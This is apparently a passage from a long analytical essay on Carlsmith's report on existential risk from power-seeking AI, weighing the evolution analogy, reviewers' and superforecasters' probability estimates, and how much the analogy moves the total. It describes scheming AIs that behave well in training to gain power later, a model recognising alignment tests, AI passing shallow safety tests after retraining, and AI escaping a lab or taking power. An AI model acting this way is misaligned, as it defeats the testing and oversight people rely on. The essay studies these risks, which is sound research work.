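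Pope applies this to a favourite example of Yudkowsky's, the human taste for ice cream. Yudkowsky treats it as training that failed to carry over to new conditions, because people evolved to want honey and gazelle meat and now want ice cream. Pope replies that modern people were never trained on gazelles. Each started with a new brain and learned in a world that contained ice cream, which activated the reward circuits for sugar and fat. He therefore treats ancient and modern humans as two separate training runs rather than one trained system in two environments. The only lesson he sees for AI is that developers shouldn't reward bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

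This explains both ice cream and sperm donation well. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favour reward circuits that would make people value it. Pope says it would have been an enormous coincidence if circuits that evolved for other purposes had done so anyway. The gap between human motives and genetic fitness is therefore a poor guide to the gap developers should expect in AI.

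Pope accepts the general conclusion Carlsmith draws from evolution. He thinks training a network on an objective almost never makes it want to maximise that objective. For example, language models predict text extremely well, but he sees no sign that they want to. If they did, they might use any influence over their future training data to choose text that was easy to predict, and he says they don't. This doesn't worry him much, because he thinks developers can instil good values without making a system care about its score.

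Pope's second essay won first prize in a contest run by Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, and this prompted *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. The response's best argument is that if humans consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, and civilisation had developed slowly over millions of years, it would be crazy not to expect something different of AI than we do now, so what actually happened must count as evidence too.

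This is logically correct, but the evidence could still be very weak. Suppose someone is 50% confident that selected systems generally pursue the criterion they were selected for. Suppose also that humans had a 2% chance of becoming fitness-seekers if this is true and a 1% chance if it is false, because they lacked the concept of fitness either way. Observing that humans seek fitness would raise this person's confidence to 67%, but observing that they don't lowers it only to 49.7%. If the chances were instead 50% and 1%, the same observation would lower it to about 34%. The disagreement is about how surprising human motives should have been, and Pope has given a good reason not to find them surprising.

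Another point in the response is harder for Pope to accommodate. If modern humans are fresh training runs, then what a learner comes to value depends heavily on its data, its abilities and the conditions of its training. Developers change all of these with every new generation of AI, and the author asks why this should reassure anyone.

Pope's distinction also doesn't apply to some of the evidence for learned proxies. The agent that ran past the coin in CoinRun was a single network that training shaped directly. Anyone who finds Pope convincing can drop evolution from Carlsmith's argument and use this example instead.

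Some newer training methods make the distinction less sharp. Developers now train models on long tasks in which a model may read, experiment and take notes before training adjusts its weights. What the model learns during the task affects its behaviour, and training shapes that learning only indirectly, a little as evolution shapes what people learn in a lifetime. Unlike a newborn with a new brain, though, the model starts each task with weights that gradient descent has already shaped, including whatever it has learned about human values.

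### How Carlsmith's use of evolution changed

By November 2023, Carlsmith had conceded something similar to Pope's main point. In *Scheming AIs*, he calls evolution a "loose analogy" and says the analogy would be closer if selection had acted on whole brains instead of genomes. *Scheming AIs* is about systems that perform well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith estimates a chance of about 25% that standard training methods would produce this behavior in a somewhat better-than-human system that has coherent goals and understands its situation.

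His basic argument for taking this seriously doesn't use evolution. It is a version of one of his three reasons from 2021, that many goals would lead a system to behave well as a means to an end. He also gives less weight than before to the idea that wrong goals are easier to learn because they are simpler. He argues that any advanced system will need detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a simpler goal gives a schemer little advantage.

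The comparison between species has lasted better. *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* announced a version less than half as long as the original, for the Oxford University Press collection *Essays on Longtermism*. The shorter version's conclusion describes AI developers as learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species", which people may not be able to control. This description keeps the worry behind the chimpanzee argument without requiring that chimpanzees and humans be in the same position.

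In 2025, Carlsmith used evolution mainly to show how AI differs from it. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on natural selection in their book, and Carlsmith replied in November with *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* The reply gives much more prominence to AI systems' early grasp of human concepts, an advantage he had only hinted at in a parenthesis in 2021. He calls it one of many notable differences from natural selection and thinks it makes human-like motives more likely. He repeated the point in a talk that December, speaking only for himself, soon after he joined Anthropic.

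By 2025 Carlsmith also had better evidence than evolution, because he could discuss how widely used models behaved in unfamiliar situations. In 2021 there were no APS systems to study, so he had to draw on humans, simulated creatures and imaginary mazes. He complained that some pessimists learn from each failure but not from the many cases in which models behave well. He still thought it quite plausible that the motives of future systems would be strange, and he called it extremely dangerous to rely on such systems to turn down chances to take power.

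The advantage he describes covers only concepts that people already have. Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* discusses philosophical questions that AI systems will face and that humans can't answer for them. On these questions, developers may be closer to evolution's position than they are with honesty, because humans have no settled concept that training could aim for. Unlike the chimpanzees, though, developers can slow down, which Carlsmith discusses in his next essay, from March.

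## What the other reviewers made of it

Two other reviewers, Nate Soares and Leopold Aschenbrenner, also used human evolution in their arguments. Soares took it as a warning that alignment will be hard to do in a hurry, while Aschenbrenner thought it gave some hope that AI systems would end up with good values. The form Open Philanthropy sent reviewers described "problems with search" in a single sentence and left out the human example, so they could accept or reject the general claim without thinking about evolution.

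Carlsmith published the reviews with a short summary of each reviewer's main objections. Only the summary of Ben Garfinkel's objections mentions evolution, but other reviewers may have agreed with the example or mentioned it in passing, which a summary of main objections would naturally leave out.

### Soares on last-minute alignment

Soares put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 above 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), he says that for this to happen, alignment only has to be too hard to finish between when one team has a sufficiently capable system and when someone deploys one. It doesn't have to be harder than every other technical problem. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code won't have bugs. He thinks the evidence suggests it won't be easy, because "if you train humans real hard for reproductive fitness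 they still invent condoms".

Soares also considered the objection that natural selection could perhaps have trained humans to maximise their fitness if it had watched for signs of diverging goals and built clever training environments. He answered that such work takes time and some mastery of the system's internals, particularly if the results have to hold up when the system operates in the real world. Carlsmith gave the objection more weight, replying that he didn't see evolution as especially strong evidence about how hard it is to avoid learned proxies when people are "actually and intelligently trying" to avoid them.

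We can't infer from the human example how well a supervised search would do in a few months or years. That depends on how competent the supervisors are, which Soares judged from his opinion of institutions rather than from biology.

One reviewer expected developers to handle dangerous AI badly. In one of his scenarios, a team notices that its AI is drawing up plans to kill everyone and retrains it until the plans no longer show up in the team's shallow tests. In another, a team deploys a system it knows to be unsafe because a government already has a copy and is using it even more recklessly. Carlsmith thought that plans for mass murder would cause much more alarm than these scenarios suggest, though he was less sure about subtler warnings. He also expected developers to have years of experience with fairly advanced systems, and to deploy them gradually enough to restrict them when problems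 appeared.

As Carlsmith expected, developers have since learned a good deal from models that misbehaved in limited ways. But Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise alignment tests showed that Soares was right to worry about retraining a model until it looks safe.

A reader of Soares's review most wanted the two men to continue this exchange. The reader thought differences over learned goals might be the main reason people disagree about AI risk. They listed "vague analogies to e.g. evolution" among several worrying signs, but they had seen no decisive argument that powerful systems would tend strongly towards the wrong goals. Another reader thought optimism about outer alignment and global coordination mattered much more, and that the optimists were badly wrong about both.

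Evolution also came up when Soares and Carlsmith discussed planning. Soares thought an AI able to design working nanotechnology would have to plan in a way that made it dangerous. Carlsmith wondered whether a more rigid system could design it. He pointed out that evolution can produce squirrels that hide nuts for the winter without giving them a general ability to work out what else would help them survive. A similarly limited AI might be very useful and still not reason its way to seizing power. Soares agreed that, if it were possible, using such a system to build nanotechnology that could save the world would be the best plan anyone currently knew of, but he did not expect it to be possible.

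### Aschenbrenner on evolved morality

Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise but thought most of this probability came from systems that were only subtly misaligned. His example was an AI that maximises GDP, understands what GDP is supposed to measure, and neglects opera. He expected developers to solve basic problems such as bad proxies because their products would be useless otherwise. He also expected other advanced AI systems to help with alignment, since he thought APS systems would arrive fairly late.

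He brought up evolution only at the sixth premise, when he considered whether humanity's permanent loss of power would be a catastrophe. He wrote that evolution is a "very naive, dumb optimization algorithm", yet humans ended up with a sophisticated morality, and he asked why an AI shouldn't too. He couldn't see how to distinguish the AI's situation from ours in advance, so he halved the probability of catastrophe at this step.

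In his reply, Carlsmith said he thought that using gradient descent to train a system to maximise clicks on a website would not give it something like human morality, or something better. He did not expect all intelligent systems to converge on the right values, and he thought the right values for us depend closely on what humans happen to care about. Some kinds of cooperation might be useful to many intelligent agents, but he doubted that this would help agents with much less power than the others.

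Aschenbrenner and Carlsmith start from the same fact, that a crude search for reproductive success produced creatures with other concerns. Carlsmith only has to show that a search can produce creatures that don't care about what it selected for, but Aschenbrenner also needs people to like what the creatures care about instead. Humans are a poor test of this because they judge the result by the values evolution gave them. If evolution had produced intelligent creatures with quite different concerns, those creatures would probably approve of their own concerns too.

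Language models' early grasp of human concepts is a better reason for hope, but it is a difference from evolution, so it doesn't support the argument from similarity.

Aschenbrenner's six probabilities multiply to about 0.5%. If he had kept Carlsmith's 95% for the sixth premise, the total would have been about 1%. Evolution was only one of his two reasons for choosing a lower figure. The other was that people would probably fight hard against a badly misaligned system, so the systems that did take over would tend to be fairly benign.

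### Evolution as a way to build AI

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, was nearly as pessimistic as Soares, with 75% for the third premise and 65% overall. In a debate about timelines under the reviews that Carlsmith posted, he discussed evolution as a possible way of building advanced AI. He asked how many chimpanzees a breeding programme would have to kill before it produced another species as intelligent as humans. If it was fewer than a trillion, he suggested, developers with enough computing power might be able to do something similar with artificial creatures, provided they started with something about as smart as a chimpanzee.

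Carlsmith replied that the argument depended heavily on its starting point, because anyone who already had an AI as capable as a chimpanzee would be much less likely to need artificial evolution. He also rejected Kokotajlo's suggestion that a large enough model would count as chimpanzee-level because it would seem smarter than a chimpanzee to people who talked with it. He said GPT-3 would plausibly pass that test, and chimpanzees can't talk. Kokotajlo agreed that a system could be better than a chimpanzee in some ways and worse in others. The argument bears on when APS systems might arrive, but not directly on what goals they would have.

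### The reviewers' estimates

Most of the reviewers thought the third premise more likely than Carlsmith did. The table compares their answers with his 40%. The overall figures are probabilities of an existential catastrophe by 2070.

| Third premise, compared with Carlsmith | Reviewer | Third premise | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Soares | 90% | over 77% |
| | Anonymous software engineer | 80% | 2% |
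| | Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
| | Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| | Nanda | 70% | 9% |
| | Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| | Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| Same | Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| Lower | Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| | Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| | Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| No answer | Anonymous computer scientist | – | under 0.001% |

The reviewers' median for the third premise is 65%, but their median overall risk is just under 3%, lower than Carlsmith's 5%. Many reviewers therefore expected alignment to be difficult but thought something else would prevent a catastrophe. The anonymous software engineer, for example, gave 80% for the third premise but only 10% for the fourth, reasoning that early warnings would probably let people correct problems before they did enormous damage.

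The philosopher David Wallace raised the objection most relevant to problems with search. He suspected that people would have to understand an AI's goals quite well to build an APS system at all, and doubted that they would teach it goals with anything as crude as training data. If he is right, developers, unlike natural selection, will not have to select candidates by behaviour alone. So far, though, developers have made AI agents much more capable without learning to specify the agents' goals directly, and they still rely heavily on examples and rewards. The software engineer similarly suggested that developers might need better control over AI decision-making before they could make systems more capable.

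David Thorstad, another philosopher, gave by far the lowest answer. He wanted a clearer account of planning and a more positive argument for instrumental convergence. Someone with these doubts could accept everything Carlsmith says about humans and still reject the third premise, since a system with the wrong goal may not seek power. The philosopher Ben Levinstein also questioned the link between intelligence and power, arguing that humans aren't especially power-seeking, but he still gave 65%.

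The remaining three were mostly concerned with other parts of the argument:

- Eli Lifland, a forecaster, thought that Carlsmith should have asked how the world could reach a state in which nobody would deploy a dangerous system. Asking how a catastrophe might happen makes it easy to forget how many different developers would have to behave safely.
- Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, thought the report treated decisions about deployment too much as rational calculations and paid too little attention to bias.
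- Christian Tarsney, a philosopher, was somewhat more optimistic about avoiding very harmful failures. He also thought that if AI systems did take power, they might be ones that humans should have empowered anyway.

At the extremes, the reviewers' estimates fit their views on the human example. Soares used it as a warning and gave 90%, while Garfinkel found it only a little concerning and gave 15%. But the two disagreed about much else. Soares expected little time and bad decisions, and Garfinkel expected training to discourage power-seeking fairly reliably, so their estimates would probably have been far apart even if neither had considered evolution. Aschenbrenner found evolution reassuring but gave the same estimate as Carlsmith because he used it at a different step of the argument.

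The overall figures also depend on how people handle a long chain of premises. Soares worried that someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will put each step at about 50%. Six such steps give about 1.6%, and three give 12.5%, whatever the subject. When he tested this on himself, his answers came to 77% for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument and 69% for the six-step version.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do have many parts, and that nobody should assign a high probability to, for example, winning the lottery and shortly afterwards being struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He thought his argument had at least three separate parts, but accepted that people can underestimate how closely such parts are connected. Garfinkel later said that his own total of 0.4% surprised him, and that he would have guessed closer to a couple of per cent. Kokotajlo's six answers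 multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he gave as his overall estimate.

### The superforecasters

In 2022, the FTX Future Fund first proposed asking superforecasters to review the report. Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed, and its contract with Good Judgment was worth $231,000. Carlsmith published the results in October 2023 in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

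The superforecasters' final median for the third premise was 58%, so they too found it more likely than Carlsmith did. They also gave higher probabilities to the first two premises, at 80% and 90%. But they gave lower probabilities than he did to the remaining premises: 25% that misaligned systems would do more than a trillion dollars of damage, 5% that this would grow into a permanent loss of human power, and 40% that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe.

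Their median for the overall risk was 1%, while the six medians multiply to about 0.2%. The two figures can differ without anyone having made a mistake, because a different person may give the middle answer to each question. In separate questions, the group gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and, if it did arrive by then, a 6% chance that it would escape control and cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

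Carlsmith doesn't mention evolution in his account of these results. The 58% can't show what the superforecasters thought of it, because the figure reflects all their reasons for expecting alignment to be hard. It does show that people can think alignment will probably be very difficult and still expect society to cope.

The results made Carlsmith somewhat less confident in his own view, but he didn't move far towards the superforecasters' view. He had read some of their written arguments and not found them very persuasive. He was also unsure how far to trust their forecasts on long-term questions, where they have less of a track record. He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did. He was particularly reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the last premise, which he regarded as largely a matter of ethics.

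Still, he recognised that he couldn't ignore them. If higher numbers would have made him more worried, lower numbers had to make him at least a little less worried. He added that good forecasters may be better at weighing considerations than at explaining how they do it, so their estimates could contain information that their written arguments don't.

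## How much of the risk estimate rests on evolution

Carlsmith didn't put a number on how much human evolution contributed to his 5% estimate, so nobody can calculate its exact share. But the probabilities he gave his six premises limit how much the example could contribute. On most reasonable assumptions, dropping it would lower his 2021 estimate by less than one percentage point.

### The six numbers

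Multiplied in order, Carlsmith's six probabilities give his total:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%

The first two figures imply a 52% chance that APS systems will be possible by 2070 and that people will have strong incentives to build them. The probability falls to about 21% with the third premise, that safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones. It falls to 13.5% with the fourth, that misaligned systems will do more than a trillion dollars of damage, and to 5.4% with the fifth, that humanity will permanently lose its power. The sixth, that this loss will be an existential catastrophe, makes little difference.

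Most of these figures have nothing to do with evolution. Carlsmith based the first on his forecast of AI progress, which drew on other investigations at Open Philanthropy. For the fourth, he weighed the warnings people would probably get from smaller failures against the number of developers and the poor prospects for international cooperation. He put the fifth at only 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less severe than the end of human control. He said he hadn't thought very much about the sixth.

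### Where evolution enters the calculation

Human evolution matters mainly to the 40% Carlsmith gives the third premise, though he doesn't mention it when he explains that figure. He expects problems with proxies and search to make a system's objectives harder to control. He adds that developers may not understand how their systems work, and that a system may deceive the people who test it. Of these four difficulties, human evolution illustrates only the problem with search, which the tree-loving agents and the maze also illustrate.

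A footnote on deception describes an experiment in simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from multiplying too quickly. After each mutation, his program measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves until it was over. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs to make it harder to recognise. The organisms evolved to copy themselves faster only some of the time, so some of them passed the test. These organisms didn't plan, so they aren't an example of a learned proxy in Carlsmith's sense. But someone who rejected the comparison with humans could still take them as a warning about relying on tests.

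Evolution is also slightly relevant to the second premise, through Yudkowsky's suggestion that planning may arise by default. Carlsmith relied mainly on the usefulness of planning. If dropping Yudkowsky's suggestion lowered that premise's probability from 80% to 75%, the total risk estimate would fall from 5.1% to 4.8%.

Even this probably overstates the effect. In his review for Open Philanthropy, Ben Garfinkel rejected Yudkowsky's suggestion but still gave the second premise a probability of 80%. He was most convinced by the argument that, with the techniques available, building planners might be the most efficient way to automate many tasks.

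### From full to practical alignment

Human evolution is better evidence about full PS-alignment than about practical PS-alignment. It suggests that developers will struggle to rule out every possible situation in which a learned proxy causes trouble, but the third premise is about practical PS-alignment, which concerns only the situations a system will actually encounter.

Carlsmith expected full PS-alignment to be very difficult, but found practical PS-alignment much harder to judge because developers have other ways to achieve it. They could build specialised systems, such as one brilliant at cancer research but bad at hacking and persuasion. They could give systems short-term goals, which leave less time to gain power and less reason to seek it. They could also control a system's options and incentives, as an employer does by paying a contractor but not giving him access to the company's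 bank account.

None of these measures would stop a system from learning the wrong goal, but they might stop it from doing much harm. Carlsmith saw problems with all of them. People will want to automate long-term projects, for example, and a system that is good enough at hacking can get access that nobody gave it.

This dilutes the evidence from evolution. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone is 90% sure that full PS-alignment will be out of reach, and thinks the third premise has a 45% chance of being true if so. The premise's probability is then about 40%. If human evolution accounts for ten of the 90 points, dropping that evidence lowers the premise's probability to 36% and the overall estimate by about 0.6 percentage points.

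The third premise also depends on which systems people will want to use. Carlsmith expects that if household robots kept killing cats, companies would have trouble selling the robots and not many cats would die. The dangerous systems are the ones that seem good enough to deploy. Developers might deploy such a system because it hides its objectives, because they are overconfident, or because it is so useful that they accept the risk before a competitor does.

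Carlsmith compares this temptation to the one scientists would face if they had engineered a species of chimpanzee to be cleverer than people. In his example, the scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for intellectual work. Garfinkel especially liked this analogy and said it had helped move him a bit on questions of deployment. Human evolution has no equivalent, because nobody had to decide whether to release humans.

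### The estimate without the human example

If the probabilities of the other five premises stay fixed, each change of ten percentage points in the third changes the total by about 1.3 points. The table gives the total for several probabilities Carlsmith might have given the third premise if he had never considered human evolution. The middle column shows how strong the evidence from evolution must be to raise each one to his actual 40%. This strength is the probability that humans would turn out as they did if the premise is true, divided by the probability that they would if it is false.

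| Third premise without the human example | Strength of evidence needed to reach 40% | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 (no evidence either way) | 5.1% |
| 35% | 1.2 | 4.5% |
| 25% | 2 | 3.2% |
| 15% | 3.8 | 1.9% |

The last row is hard to believe. No probability can exceed 100%, so evidence of strength 3.8 requires the probability of the human outcome to be at most about 26% if the premise is false. Someone would have to think that if AI alignment were going to be manageable, humans would probably have evolved to care above all about their genes. But our ancestors had no concept of genes, so they would probably have cared about other things either way. Even the second row requires about a 19% chance that humans would have become fitness-seekers if the premise is false, so the true effect of the example is probably no larger than the drop from 5.1% to 4.5%.

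The table could understate the effect, however, because evidence that systems often learn the wrong goals would also affect later premises. Carlsmith thought serious failures were more likely to continue if developers hadn't solved the basic technical problem. If dropping the human example took five percentage points off each of the third, fourth and fifth premises, the overall estimate would fall to 3.6%.

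The effect also depends on the probabilities a person gives the other premises. Changing the probability of the third premise by ten percentage points would change Garfinkel's total by only about 0.27 points, because he gave lower probabilities to most of the other premises. With the superforecasters' medians in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the total would change by less than 0.04 points.

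### Why Garfinkel's total is so much lower

Garfinkel criticised the evolution analogy at length, but most of the difference between his total risk estimate of only 0.4% and Carlsmith's higher one has other causes.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Garfinkel | Carlsmith's figure ÷ Garfinkel's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems possible and affordable | 65% | 30% | 2.2 |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |
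| 3. Safe ones much harder to build | 40% | 15% | 2.7 |
| 4. Over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 50% | 1.3 |
| 5. Permanent loss of human power | 40% | 30% | 1.3 |
| 6. An existential catastrophe | 95% | 75% | 1.3 |
| **All six** | **5.1%** | **0.4%** | **12.7** |

In his review for Open Philanthropy, Garfinkel called the third premise the most important point of disagreement, and it accounts for the largest single factor in the gap between his estimate and Carlsmith's. The first premise accounts for a factor of 2.2, and the last three together account for about the same. If Garfinkel had accepted Carlsmith's 40% for the third premise and changed nothing else, his total would have been 1.1%, about a fifth of Carlsmith's.

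Several of Garfinkel's reasons for choosing 15% have nothing to do with evolution. One is a thought experiment about a toy car that can either start its engine or leave it off. If it starts the engine, it then has ten options for changing its speed at each of five later steps. That makes 100,000 possible journeys with the engine on and only one with it off, so starting the engine would be the better choice for almost any goal. But trainers who penalise the car whenever it starts its engine will quickly get a car that stays where it is. Finer control over the speed would multiply the possible journeys without making the training any harder. Garfinkel therefore doubted that we can infer much from the usefulness of power about how hard it is to train a system not to seek it, though he allowed that planning might change this.

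Garfinkel also pointed out that some failures are much less natural than others. Anyone can make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of making trousers produces exploding ones by accident. With planes, it is easier to make one that flies than one that flies safely. He thought it was an open question whether building a useful AI that won't kill everyone is more like building a safe plane or more like making trousers that don't explode.

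Carlsmith liked the example and replied that much of the concern about AI depends on the assumption that power-seeking is a natural failure for systems that plan. If that assumption is false, he wrote, "things are really looking up". So the two men's disagreement about the third premise has more to do with instrumental convergence than with natural selection.

Garfinkel's 15% may partly reflect how he defined misaligned power-seeking. He wasn't sure what counted and assumed that it had to reach some minimum level of seriousness, so he would have been answering a slightly narrower question.

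AI has advanced quickly since the two men wrote, which makes their disagreement about the first premise less important. Someone who is now certain of that premise would get 7.9% from Carlsmith's other figures and 1.35% from Garfinkel's, reducing the ratio between their estimates from 12.7 to about 5.9. Evolution would matter somewhat more to this person, because each ten-point change in the probability of the third premise would change Carlsmith's total by two points instead of 1.3.

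### How firm the figures are

Carlsmith asked readers to hold his numbers very lightly. In the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he said that trying low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 0.1% to about 40%. He added that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Human evolution might contribute about half a percentage point, which is small compared with these ranges.

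A commenter on the draft thought 5% was far too low. It amounts to 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, and the commenter argued that if one is coming, a careful study shouldn't leave people that confident that it isn't. Carlsmith took this seriously, but said 5% could also be too high, and that people needed to look at the evidence for each premise. Another commenter doubted that a six-step argument was a good way to find the truth. A third replied that good forecasters often divide questions this way, though the longest chain they remembered using had four steps.

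Carlsmith shared some of Soares's worry that a long chain of premises pushes the overall risk estimate too low. But the forecaster Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, was uneasy about treating a low estimate only as a sign of bias, since it may be low because several separate things have to go wrong. He suggested giving some weight to both explanations, and on the whole he thought AI risk does require several things to go wrong.

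As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to alignment being much harder, and 20% to the resulting systems causing an existential catastrophe, which multiply to about 4.6%. He lowered the alignment figure from 40% because this version doesn't assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them fewer unsafe systems would be attractive enough to deploy. He admitted this was a weak check, since he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. But changing the alignment figure by ten percentage points still changes the total by 1.3 points, so the importance of evolution hardly depends on the number of premises.

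The six premises also leave out some ways that AI could take power. A system might escape from a laboratory before anyone decided to deploy it, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, even without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases. A learned proxy could be the cause in these cases too, so evolution has some bearing on the extra points.

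### The rise to over 10%

When Carlsmith raised his estimate to over 10% in May 2022, he added a short note to the report without giving reasons or new figures for the premises. His concern about problems with search may have grown, but the higher total doesn't require it. At least three different changes would have brought his original figures to about 10%:

- raising the third premise alone from 40% to 78%
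- treating the first two premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged, which gives 9.9%
- raising each of the first five premises by about a seventh, to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46%

Carlsmith described a more general change of mind in his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*. When he first heard about the danger, in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later found the arguments strong, but the danger still didn't feel real to him. He used to treat this as an important sign that the arguments might be wrong, but by 2023 he trusted the feeling less. He compared himself to young men who go to war knowing that some of their friends will probably die, but don't really expect it until they see it happen. A change like this could raise someone's overall estimate without new evidence for any particular premise.

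The essay also contains a rule that applies to Carlsmith's own revision. People with consistent beliefs should never think it more than 50% likely that their estimate of a risk will later double. If someone at 5% thought there was a 60% chance of later reaching 10%, the average of their possible future estimates would be at least 6%, so they should already be above 5%. Carlsmith's estimate at least doubled in 13 months. The original 5% could still have been reasonable, because the rule allows up to an even chance of doubling. But if he had expected in 2021 that his estimate would rise, he should have started with a higher number.

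In October 2023 Carlsmith wrote that he had become more sceptical of his own view, partly because of the superforecasters and partly because financial markets and academic economists generally didn't seem to expect AI to cause explosive economic growth. He didn't give a new total. The following month he published an estimate of about 25% for scheming, but this is not a revised figure for the third premise, because it doesn't address whether a safe alternative would be much harder to build or whether anyone would deploy the scheming system.
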